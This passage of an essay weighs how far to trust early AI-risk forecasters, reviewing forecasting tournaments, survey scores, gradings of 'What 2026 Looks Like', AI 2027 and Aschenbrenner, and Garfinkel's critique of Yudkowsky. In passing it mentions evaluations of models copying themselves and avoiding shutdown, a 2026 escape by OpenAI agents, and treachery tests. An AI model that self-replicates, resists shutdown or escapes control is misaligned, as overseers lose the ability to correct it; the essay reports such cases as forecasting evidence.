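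Accurate forecasters don't share one view of the danger, so a reader can't decide how worried to be about 2100 by finding out which side the best forecasters of 2025 are on. Their views could still be better than other people's, but nobody can score those views yet because the long-run questions are unresolved. A correlation shows only whether accurate forecasters tend to give higher or lower estimates than inaccurate ones. If the right answer were 5%, accurate forecasters might all say about 5%, while half of the inaccurate ones said almost zero and the other half said 10%. The two groups would have about the same average, so the correlation would be close to zero even though the accurate group had much better judgment.

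A real link could also have gone undetected because most participants were fairly good, which left little difference in skill to measure, and because many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. More of the questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

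*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion between people more and less convinced of AI risk hardly changed either side's views. The most convinced made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. Karger and colleagues suggest that people search more freely for evidence that suits them when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. That may be right, but someone who thinks the danger begins only when machines surpass people would also make extreme forecasts only about the distant future, without any such bias.

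The superforecasters have since changed their minds about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys experts and superforecasters regularly, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with answers from spring 2026. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, superforecasters' ratings rose by 0.39 points and experts' by 0.20, which left the groups close together. The superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence, 2047, is now slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. Perhaps the habit of correcting mistakes carries over to new subjects better than the accuracy of first impressions does, but anyone who relied on the superforecasters' first impressions in 2022 would still have been badly misled.

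Both groups may still be too cautious. In 2025 each gave about a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, whose own estimate was 40%, explains that the institute behind the prizes waits at least two years after publication before recognizing a solution, and that this may have lowered the estimates.

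### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried to find out why thoughtful people disagree so much about AI risk. It recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, all specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in effective altruism suggested the specialists. The Institute chose the two groups because they disagreed, so their estimates don't represent the views of forecasters or specialists in general.

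The median skeptic initially put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse with no recovery) by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. After eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Some of that movement had nothing to do with the discussion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention AI had started getting from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

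Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and ought to change people's minds. Each person said how much they would change their view after a yes and after a no, and the researchers weighted these shifts by how likely the person thought each answer was. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar testing group would find that a model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would close an expected 1.2 points or so of a 22.7-point gap.

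The expected change is small partly because the skeptics thought a yes had only about a 1% chance. They said a yes would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe tenfold, from about 0.1% to 1%, which is still far below 20%. The 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents is relevant to this question but doesn't answer it, since it is easier for agents to escape from one environment than to survive every attempt to switch them off.

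The two sides agreed on more than you would expect from their headline numbers. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population. Much of the dispute was over timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450.

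The skeptics also started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the skeptics distrusted as a way of predicting anything. Matthews shared that distrust but moved towards the concerned group's view when AI took off. However, one success for abstract reasoning doesn't show which steps of the next argument are sound. The Institute lists as an open question whether people who trust such arguments forecast more accurately.

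It also asks how much we should trust one side about 2100 if that side turns out to be mostly right about AI in 2030. Most of the participants had in effect answered that we should not trust it very much.

### Must a record come from the same subject?

Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, has argued that a good track record is a reason to defer to someone only if it comes from "the literal domain" in question, because people with good views on their own subject often have crazy views on others. He would also defer to people from a field that strongly selects for being right, such as mathematics, to people whose arguments he has repeatedly checked and found correct, and to honest people who are much smarter than he is.

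Larsen concludes that superforecasters' opinions on AI risk should hardly move a reader at all. They have repeatedly underestimated AI, despite their skill in geopolitics. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey of predictions in which Larsen thought the top scorers were specialists in AI risk, although he admits he noticed only the names he knew. The superforecasters he has met seemed smart and reasonable but knew little about AI. They relied on points such as how rarely new technologies have caused extinctions. He thinks this is the wrong comparison because a superintelligence is more like a new and smarter species.

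Several people who know forecasting well agreed with him. One, who had worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, found that top forecasters often didn't know the arguments for AI risk and weren't interested in learning them. Lack of knowledge or interest can't be the whole explanation, though. The skeptics in the Institute's project spent a median of 80 hours on it, compared with 31 for the concerned group, and could summarize their opponents' case well, but they still put the risk at 0.12% at the end.

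Another supporter of Larsen's conclusion suggested considering how much specialist knowledge a question needs, rather than just which field it belongs to. Chess experts are better than superforecasters at predicting the best chess move, and grantmakers are probably better at predicting which grants will succeed. Generalists do best on questions that need broad knowledge and little specialist detail, such as geopolitical ones. It is unclear where long-range AI questions fall between geopolitics and chess.

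The most substantial reply was that the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on the technology, regulation and how quickly companies and the public adopt AI, and nobody has a proven record on all three. The critic argued that people in this situation too easily conclude that their own reasoning should get more weight, when averaging several partly independent opinions would usually serve them better. The critic agreed that superforecasters' misses on AI should shift some trust to specialists who had done better, but said that a few people beating them on one kind of hard question doesn't justify adopting those people's whole worldview. The critic also thought Larsen's argument was somewhat circular, since he was using his own views on AI to decide that superforecasters reason badly about it. Larsen replied that it is legitimate to decide whether to trust someone by checking their arguments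 using your own judgment.

A strict rule that good judgment in one field doesn't carry over to another also weakens the case for the early movers. If a record in geopolitics is no evidence of good judgment about AI, then a record of predicting AI's abilities is only weak evidence of good judgment about whether AI will kill people, and weaker still about whether a treaty would hold. Anyone who relaxes the rule enough to count the early movers' success on those questions must also give some weight to the superforecasters' record.

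### COVID-19 and FTX

Admirers of the circles around AI risk often cite COVID-19 as an example of their good judgment outside AI. In February 2020, weeks before the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic on March 11, some rationalist bloggers were urging readers to stock up and prepare, while many officials and journalists were still telling people not to worry. As with AI, the bloggers followed a growth curve to an alarming conclusion without waiting for institutions to agree.

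The community's early alarm about the virus counts in its favor, though the evidence is mostly scattered posts and memories. Nobody seems to have compared its forecasts with those of other groups, such as epidemiologists, some of whom were also alarmed early, or counted how many members said nothing. Buying extra food is cheap enough to make sense at a 10% risk, so it is weak evidence of what probability a person had in mind. Forecasts about the virus could be checked within weeks, which makes them a much better test of near-term forecasting than of views about the rest of the century.

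The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 embarrassed the effective altruism movement. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the exchange, was the movement's most famous donor, and his Future Fund supported work on AI risk. Leading figures in the movement had advised the fund or praised him in public. The fund's staff resigned after the collapse, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

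Professional investors missed the fraud too, though they had more money at stake and more reason to look at the accounts. So the failure doesn't show that the movement's judgment was worse than other people's, only that being early about AI didn't visibly protect it. Even the auditors Kahneman and Klein describe had trouble with fraud. But recognizing that a charming founder is dishonest is closer to what AI policy requires than forecasting a benchmark is. People who want to make AI safe have to decide which companies to fund, whose promises to believe and whom to trust with very powerful AI.

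## How have early movers' later predictions about AI turned out?

Early movers' predictions about next year's AI are much easier to check than their claims about treaties or extinction. Several of them have published dated predictions since 2021, and many of those dates have now passed. The best-known records belong to people who count as early only under the later cutoffs. Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo were forecasting AI before ChatGPT came out, but long after Bostrom and Yudkowsky had started to worry about it.

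### A survey of worried forecasters

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict how AI would develop by the end of that year. It received answers from 421 people, most of whom had seen its newsletter or posts on X. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, worked with AI Digest and Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project to analyze the answers.

The respondents were unusual in mostly sharing the early movers' outlook. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. But few of them can have been early by the standards of 2015, because most of those with experience in AI had five years of it or less.

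| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems, where 1 matches a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
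| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The revenue figures are annualized, meaning that they take the latest month's revenue and multiply it by twelve.

Most of the benchmark forecasts were good. The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but partly because opposite errors canceled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were typically far too low, and those made after it were somewhat too high.

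Respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise the danger rating it gives its own models for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Many respondents had doubted that AI could give amateurs meaningful help with such weapons, so a group known for worrying about AI underestimated this risk.

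Cotra came 3rd and Peter Wildeford 14th, which fits Matthews's trust in them. Cotra's result is more impressive because she answered about a week before the o3 announcement. Kokotajlo, who also answered before the announcement, came 41st of the 413 people on the leaderboard but 8th of the 138 who answered that early, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Two of his colleagues came 10th and 16th.

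These are good results, but the project lists only staff who agreed to share their names, and a third-place finish could be luck. Eli Lifland, who also works at the project, decided how each question turned out and chose the scoring method. He kept his own entry anonymous for that reason.

The survey can't show that people who worry about AI forecast it better than skeptics do, because hardly any skeptics took part. Skeptics might have done worse on mathematics and better on public concern, or they might have looked at the same graphs and given the same answers. Applying Bayes' rule would require knowing how often each group would have been right, and the survey provides that information only for people who worry.

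Even within the group, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored only slightly worse for 2025 than people who expected it later, and a gap that size would arise by chance about 39% of the time. Somebody's 2025 score therefore helps little in deciding whether to believe their date for human-level AI.

### How other people did

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares his own forecasts with those of superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and the public.

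In August 2025 Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, where he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Most of the panel predicted a lower score. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Months before Todd joined the panel, the AI Digest respondents had predicted a score of more than 32% by the end of 2025. The respondents and the panel may have started from different figures, since OpenAI reported about 24% for o3 while Epoch AI measured about 19%. Still, this is some evidence that people who took rapid progress seriously forecast it better than a broader group did.

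Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies expected progress to be faster than it was. Todd says you would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Several of these executives took powerful AI seriously early on, but they also have an obvious motive to exaggerate, so it is hard to say whether their forecasts reflect foresight, inside knowledge or salesmanship.

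OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, earlier than almost everyone had expected AI to solve a problem of that kind. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap than there turned out to be between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

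### Kokotajlo's story about 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published the essay "What 2026 Looks Like". He wrote it as a history of the next five years, making his best guess about 2022, then a guess about 2023 that followed from it, and so on.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) gives grades for the first three years:

| Grade | Predictions for 2022 | Predictions for 2023 | Predictions for 2024 |
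|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Partly correct or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| All | 9 | 10 | 16 |

Of the 35 predictions, 19 were fully correct, 9 were partly correct and 7 were wrong. (The published totals for the last two groups are each one too low.) The fully correct share fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, as you would expect in a story where each year builds on the one before.

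One reader did all the grading in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and changed several scores after talking to Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Some of the predictions could hardly fail, such as "the hype is building", one of the nine for 2022. Others were much more specific. Kokotajlo wrote that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, and one commenter pointed to a model from that year that used about 3 × 10²⁵.

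The reader also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend supporting it). Every completely wrong prediction was rated at least 3, so Kokotajlo was completely wrong only where he had gone beyond what experts already agreed on.

Comparing this record with other people's is harder. The yearly figures work out to an average of about 1.3 for Kokotajlo on a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 is fully correct. The research group Arb had used the same scale for the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who averaged 0.82. But Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average, while the graded part of Kokotajlo's essay covers only about three years. The essay also gets attention partly because it turned out well, and the same is true of the early movers themselves.

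Kokotajlo went through his whole essay in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He said he had started with the technology of 2021 and asked what the obvious next step would be, then the step after that. He expected text-predicting programs to become chatbots, which would learn to write notes to themselves before answering, and then to work together and check one another's work. All of this happened at roughly the times he gave, though he thinks he was lucky to get the exact years right.

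His predictions about how people would use the technology were less accurate. He expected widespread AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet by 2026, with liberals and conservatives using entirely separate technology. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this". He used to think governments and companies had simply been slower to misuse AI than he feared, but he is no longer sure. He now suggests that technology companies lost interest in policing political speech.

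He also thinks the propaganda might be as powerful as he predicted without anyone noticing, because people who run fake accounts don't publish their results. That is possible, but it is hard to give him credit for a prediction that could come true without anyone knowing.

This failed prediction matters more than his others, such as expecting too many new chip factories or AI agents that learn by playing the board game Diplomacy, because it was a warning about harm. Kokotajlo still thinks the methods he described are technically possible, so he was apparently wrong about whether powerful people would use them and how well they would work. Many warnings about AI catastrophe also depend on inferring what somebody will do with AI from what it could do.

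One of his successful predictions was more closely related to AI's dangers. He wrote that safety researchers would set up situations in which an AI could benefit from treachery, that the results would be confusing, and that people would argue about them. Collier says this happened a lot in 2025. The prediction was about the debate over dangerous AI, so its success doesn't show which side is right.

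### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious scenario, in which AI systems take over the work of AI researchers during 2027 and soon become superintelligent. The scenario attracted a lot of attention before most of its dates arrived, so people can't have picked it out because it succeeded.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published the first grading of the AI 2027 scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace, so AI took about three months to make the progress that the scenario predicted for two. They judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

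The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise by 13 points by the middle of 2025, but it rose by only 2.5. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation was several months behind the prediction.

Kokotajlo and Lifland were grading their own work, but they don't seem to have been lenient. A plain average of all the predictions would have given 75%. According to the AI Futures Project, they preferred to average by category, which gave the lower figure, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and they thought those were less informative about AI's abilities. They also pointed out an error in a graph they had published with the scenario. AI's ability to do long coding tasks was advancing at 66% of the pace expected in the mistaken graph, but was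 slightly ahead of the corrected version.

They later raised their overall estimate to 75%, and in August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70–90%. The estimate may have risen partly because they had stopped counting some of the older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the average hid the most important result. The story depends on AI speeding up AI research, and on that measure the first grading gave a pace of only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that the figure was low mostly because he and his colleagues had overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers in early 2025, and that the help had since grown about as fast as they expected. This is a reasonable defense of their forecast of the trend, but it also means they misjudged the present, which should be easier to get right than the future.

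Nine months after the first grading, this measure looked very different. METR, an independent testing group, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which puts this part of the story five months ahead of schedule.

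The evidence that AI is speeding up AI R&D is strong enough to take seriously, but the size of the speedup is uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates of the total speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

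If METR is right, the scenario has done better than its authors' subsequent forecasts. They moved their expected dates later during 2025 and began moving them earlier in April 2026, when Kokotajlo's median date for automating coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). As late as August, even under the project's most aggressive model, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November was less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues now all think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

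If they get credit for the scenario, the 4% should count too. They deserve credit for publishing the model's failure themselves and looking for its cause. But a reader who deferred to them would have held different views in April 2025, January 2026 and November 2026, so it matters which of those views the record supports.

It is also unclear which forecast to grade. AI 2027 describes human-level AI arriving in 2027, which its forecasters have said they considered the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. Progress that keeps pace with the scenario would confirm it, and slightly slower progress would still fit the medians. The two forecasts are consistent, but together they make it difficult to count modest delays against the forecasters.

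### Aschenbrenner's essay

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) human-level AI by 2027, enormous spending on computing power and an arms race between the United States and China. People who graded the essay in the first half of 2026 agreed that he had been right about the growth of computing power and had, if anything, underestimated investment. A two-year scorecard of eight of his main claims rated three on track, one wrong, two undecided and two too early to judge.

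The one prediction it marked wrong was that freely available models would fall far behind those of the leading American companies. By mid-2026, the best Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind. Aschenbrenner's advice to treat AI companies' secrets as a matter of national security depends on those secrets giving a lasting advantage, so an error here also weakens part of his plan. Some readers disputed the grade because the most capable models still belong to private companies.

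These scorecards depend heavily on when someone fills them in. In March 2026 one grader called revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. He had expected AI revenue to reach $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026, and the highest estimate at the time was $60 billion. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July. A grader who required one company to reach that figure alone would still mark the prediction wrong, since Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September.

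The graders also relied heavily on the AI model Claude to find and assess the evidence. Checking a long essay this way takes little work, but a person still has to decide what a vague sentence meant, and the scores are sensitive to that decision.

### Could a trend line have done as well?

Many of these successful forecasts came largely from extending past trends, which takes no special foresight. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat that method. Epoch AI's analysis doesn't score a forecaster who only extends trends, but Cotra's predictions give some idea of how one would have done.

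On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reviewed her answers to the 2025 survey. She had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark, as well as the level of public concern. She says she "completely bombed" the revenue question, where she predicted about $17 billion and the answer was about $30.5 billion. She placed third because she did well compared with other people, even though some of her predictions were far off.

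She had made the revenue forecast by multiplying the survey's starting figure by a growth rate. That figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the correct one at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, so with the right starting figure they would have forecast at most $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold, so simple trend-following would also have produced too low a forecast, even with good data.

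In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the best AI's "time horizon", as measured by METR, would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. An AI with a 24-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on software tasks that would take a human expert 24 hours. The best model at the time had a time horizon of nearly five hours. Since 2019 the figure had doubled a little less than twice a year, and at that rate it would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra chose a higher number because progress might have sped up.

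A model released in February reached about 12 hours, although the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. Within two months of making her original forecast, she thought it was much too low and guessed that AI would reach more than 100 hours by the end of the year (Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026)).

Cotra's problem was choosing which trend to follow. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of seven months for the original trend and about three and a half months for recent models. Starting from a time horizon of 4.8 hours in November 2025, the slower trend gives about 17 hours after 13 months, and the faster one gives about 63. Todd had the same problem in early 2025. He often chose a number halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer, faster one, but progress followed the faster one.

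So even the forecasts that look mechanical involved some judgment. People who already expected AI to speed up had a reason to choose the steeper trend line, and in 2025 and 2026 this usually made their forecasts more accurate. It would have made them less accurate if progress had returned to its earlier rate, and two years is a short time to judge whether these forecasters had insight or a preference that happened to be right.

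Kokotajlo's best predictions from 2021 are harder to explain in this way. He used Cotra's work on the growth of models to predict their size, but he couldn't have worked out from a graph of model sizes that developers would start making models think longer before answering. These predictions are stronger evidence of skill than a benchmark forecast that happened to be close.

Cotra also listed five things that AI would still be unable to do by the end of 2026, and was about 80% sure of each. One was writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026, so Cotra got that one wrong. But at 80% confidence she should expect to miss about one in five, so we need the results for the whole list to judge her calibration fairly.

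### Does it help with forecasts of catastrophe?

The forecasters in these records were better at predicting what AI would be able to do than how people would respond. In the AI Digest survey, about a third of respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained the answer, almost exactly the 80% expected. On revenue and public concern, the average was only 65%. With just seven questions, one or two surprises could account for the difference. But the reader who graded Kokotajlo's 2021 essay also thought that his technical predictions had generally done better than his social ones.

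The clearest shared mistake was to overestimate public concern. The survey's respondents overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's biggest problem by more than a factor of three. Cotra's forecast was also too high, and the AI Futures Project calls overestimating public concern its biggest predictive error. The groups overlap and read one another's work, so these mistakes aren't independent. Still, they suggest that people who think about AI all day tend to overestimate how much others think about it.

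Some readers of the August update said that public concern shouldn't count when grading a forecast of AI's progress, because public attention doesn't change how fast AI advances. That makes sense if the only question is when a particular kind of AI will arrive, but much less sense if the question is how likely a catastrophe is, because whether governments act in time depends partly on whether voters care.

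The August update also counts a section about China as a miss. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government has brought the country's AI companies together and made computing power a national priority by mid-2026. The authors admit that they aren't experts on China, but they think they would have heard if this had happened. Revenue is the main exception to the pattern, because it depends on how people respond to AI and has still exceeded what *AI 2027* predicted.

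A commenter on Second Thoughts raised the more basic problem that *AI 2027* tells two stories. In the first, AI improves quickly but recognizably until early 2027. In the second, it suddenly takes over most office work and then becomes superintelligent. Accurate predictions in the first story don't show that the second will happen. Replying to a similar point in the blog post, Lifland said the first story should still produce some evidence about the second, if people look carefully. METR's findings at Anthropic are an example, because the second story begins with AI speeding up its own development. The findings give no direct evidence about what goals a superintelligence would have or whether people could control it.

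Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record from 2021 should make her trust *AI 2027*. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he replied. He pointed out that *AI 2027* covers fewer years than the 2021 essay but more technological change. The 2021 essay went from programs that predict text to agents that use computers. Measured by change rather than years, *AI 2027* was the harder forecast, because it goes through several more changes of that size, ending with one that nobody has ever seen.

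The forecasts of disaster are almost impossible to grade. For 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would automate nearly all AI research and a 0.5% chance that people would permanently lose control of some AI systems. METR's report has already made the 10% forecast look less extreme. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra argues that simply extrapolating the speedup in AI research points to superintelligence within a year.

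But suppose 2026 ends without a loss of control. Cotra gave that outcome a 99.5% chance, and someone ten times as worried would have given it 95%. The likelihood ratio is 99.5 divided by 95, or about 1.05. At that rate, it would take about 15 years without a loss of control to make Cotra's estimate twice as credible as the other.

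## Should early thinkers be trusted for their ideas, their probabilities or both?

Eliezer Yudkowsky did as much as anyone to work out why advanced AI might be dangerous, and by 2022 he was telling people that it was almost certain to kill them. Readers who valued his ideas still had to decide how much to trust that estimate. In June of that year, Ben Garfinkel's *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022) advised members of the effective altruism movement to be wary of it. Others who worked on AI safety disagreed with Garfinkel, and with one another, about what to take from a thinker who had been early.

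### Garfinkel's case

Yudkowsky had recently written in an essay that the most humanity could hope for was to "die with dignity". The essay alarmed many people, but Garfinkel thought it contained hardly any new arguments and would have had far less effect if someone else had written it. He concluded that people were adopting Yudkowsky's probability largely because it was Yudkowsky's.

Garfinkel argued only that people should not defer to Yudkowsky on the size of the risk any more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. He recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and noted that Yudkowsky had never asked for deference. Garfinkel estimated the chance that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high. But he feared that people who put the chance near 100% would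 neglect other dangers, suffer needless anxiety and make the movement look like a cult.

Garfinkel supported the thesis with six examples from Yudkowsky's past. The clearest failure concerns nanotechnology, meaning machines that can build almost anything atom by atom. In an essay last updated in 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought it was powerful enough to destroy the planet and that people were virtually certain to misuse it. His solution was to build a superintelligence first. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of why Yudkowsky's institute was founded, and the institute began by trying to build AI itself.

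One commenter compared bringing up the forecast to digging up somebody's silly high school essay. Garfinkel replied that very few people that age decide that a new technology is about to kill everyone, found an organization to prevent it and devote years to the work. He also thought the forecast was relevant because it closely resembled the current one. Both predicted near-certain doom soon from a technology that didn't exist yet.

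The resemblance is real, but Yudkowsky's date was less eccentric than it looks. He mentioned in the same essay that Eric Drexler, the pioneer of the field, was then predicting about 2013. Yudkowsky had taken an optimistic expert's date and made it three years earlier, so his mistake was partly in whom he believed. His near-certainty that the result would be extinction is harder to excuse in this way.

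### The debate with Hanson

The other example looks more complicated in hindsight. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about whether an AI could improve itself extremely quickly, which they nicknamed "foom". They debated it again in person in 2011. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement using a few deep insights to write a program clever enough to rewrite itself. Soon afterwards, the program would be powerful enough to take over the world. Hanson thought progress would depend much more on computing power and accumulated knowledge.

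Yudkowsky pointed out that a person's genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte, and that a fairly small change in design seems to separate human brains from chimpanzee brains. If so, a small amount of code might be enough for intelligence. Garfinkel found these reasons far too weak for such an extreme prediction. Even if the code for a human-level mind is short, turning it into a mind might take an enormous amount of computing power, in which case insight wouldn't be the bottleneck.

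Garfinkel also wrote that Yudkowsky had found it at least plausible that economic output could rise by twenty powers of ten in little more than a week. According to Garfinkel's footnote, Hanson had raised the figure, and Yudkowsky had answered that it didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected some years of work before the AI reached a critical point. Garfinkel thought the prediction would be just as extreme with ten powers of ten and a delay, which is fair, but a reader who skipped the footnote would get a worse impression than the exchange supports.

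AI has since come out of some of the largest and most expensive computing projects in history, so Hanson was right about computing power. He was wrong about other things. He had praised Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts about the world by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores the debate claim by claim, judges that Yudkowsky was obviously right to dismiss Cyc. Another reader thought Yudkowsky did clearly better on how soon powerful AI would come and how general its design would be, and Hanson did clearly better on the importance of computing power, huge investments and large projects that sell their products to the world.

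Nobody has settled the central question, whether progress will become explosive once AI can do AI research. Yudkowsky's defenders say he always expected progress to speed up at that point, so smooth progress before then doesn't refute him. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up work at Anthropic suggests that his prediction is starting to be tested, though at a giant company rather than in a small project.

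Hanson and Yudkowsky were both taking superhuman AI seriously when they debated it in 2008, and each contributed ideas that the other lacked. Yet according to one reader's summary, Hanson now puts the chance of doom below 1% and Yudkowsky puts it above 99%. Part of this gap comes from how they define doom, because Yudkowsky would count some futures that Hanson might welcome. Even so, a reader could use ideas from both men but would have to choose between their probabilities.

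### What hand-picked mistakes can show

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked". He said that a fuller survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better, and that there was about a 50% chance he would later want to correct something in the post. He defended the method by arguing that Yudkowsky already had a very high reputation and often drew attention to his own successes.

Choosing only the failures creates the same problem as choosing only the successes. Suppose that nine in ten good forecasters with 25 years of published writing have made at least six bad predictions, and that all poor forecasters have. Finding six bad predictions would then be only 1.1 times as likely for a poor forecaster as for a good one. Garfinkel's evidence is stronger than this to the extent that his examples, unlike most good forecasters' mistakes, involve dramatic beliefs held with great confidence.

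In a long comment after the discussion, Garfinkel said it was fair to call his main claim under-supported. He had named two reasons to give Yudkowsky extra weight: Yudkowsky had probably thought about the subject longest and had developed many of the original arguments. But Garfinkel had never explained why the failures canceled these reasons out. He also said he would have qualified or dropped one of the other four examples, and made clearer that he was criticizing Yudkowsky's confidence in sudden progress, since sudden progress could still happen.

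He also regretted not explaining where the examples had come from. A few years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing-list discussions to learn the field's history, and had formed the impression that some dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage. He first meant to argue that, but then realized that the examples were the ones that came to mind and that he couldn't show they were typical without much more work, so he added the warning about cherry-picking instead.

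Garfinkel stood by the rest. He pointed out that the first person to take seriously the idea that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it did. Other things being equal, he would give pioneers somewhat more weight because they have usually thought about their subject for longer. But they may be attached to their theory, and some may have been early because they became confident before the evidence justified it. Someone who first dismissed the idea and later accepted it has at least shown an open mind. Garfinkel's example was Holden Karnofsky. On this view, Karnofsky's initial mistake, together with his account of it, is a reason to trust him.

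### Ngo's reply

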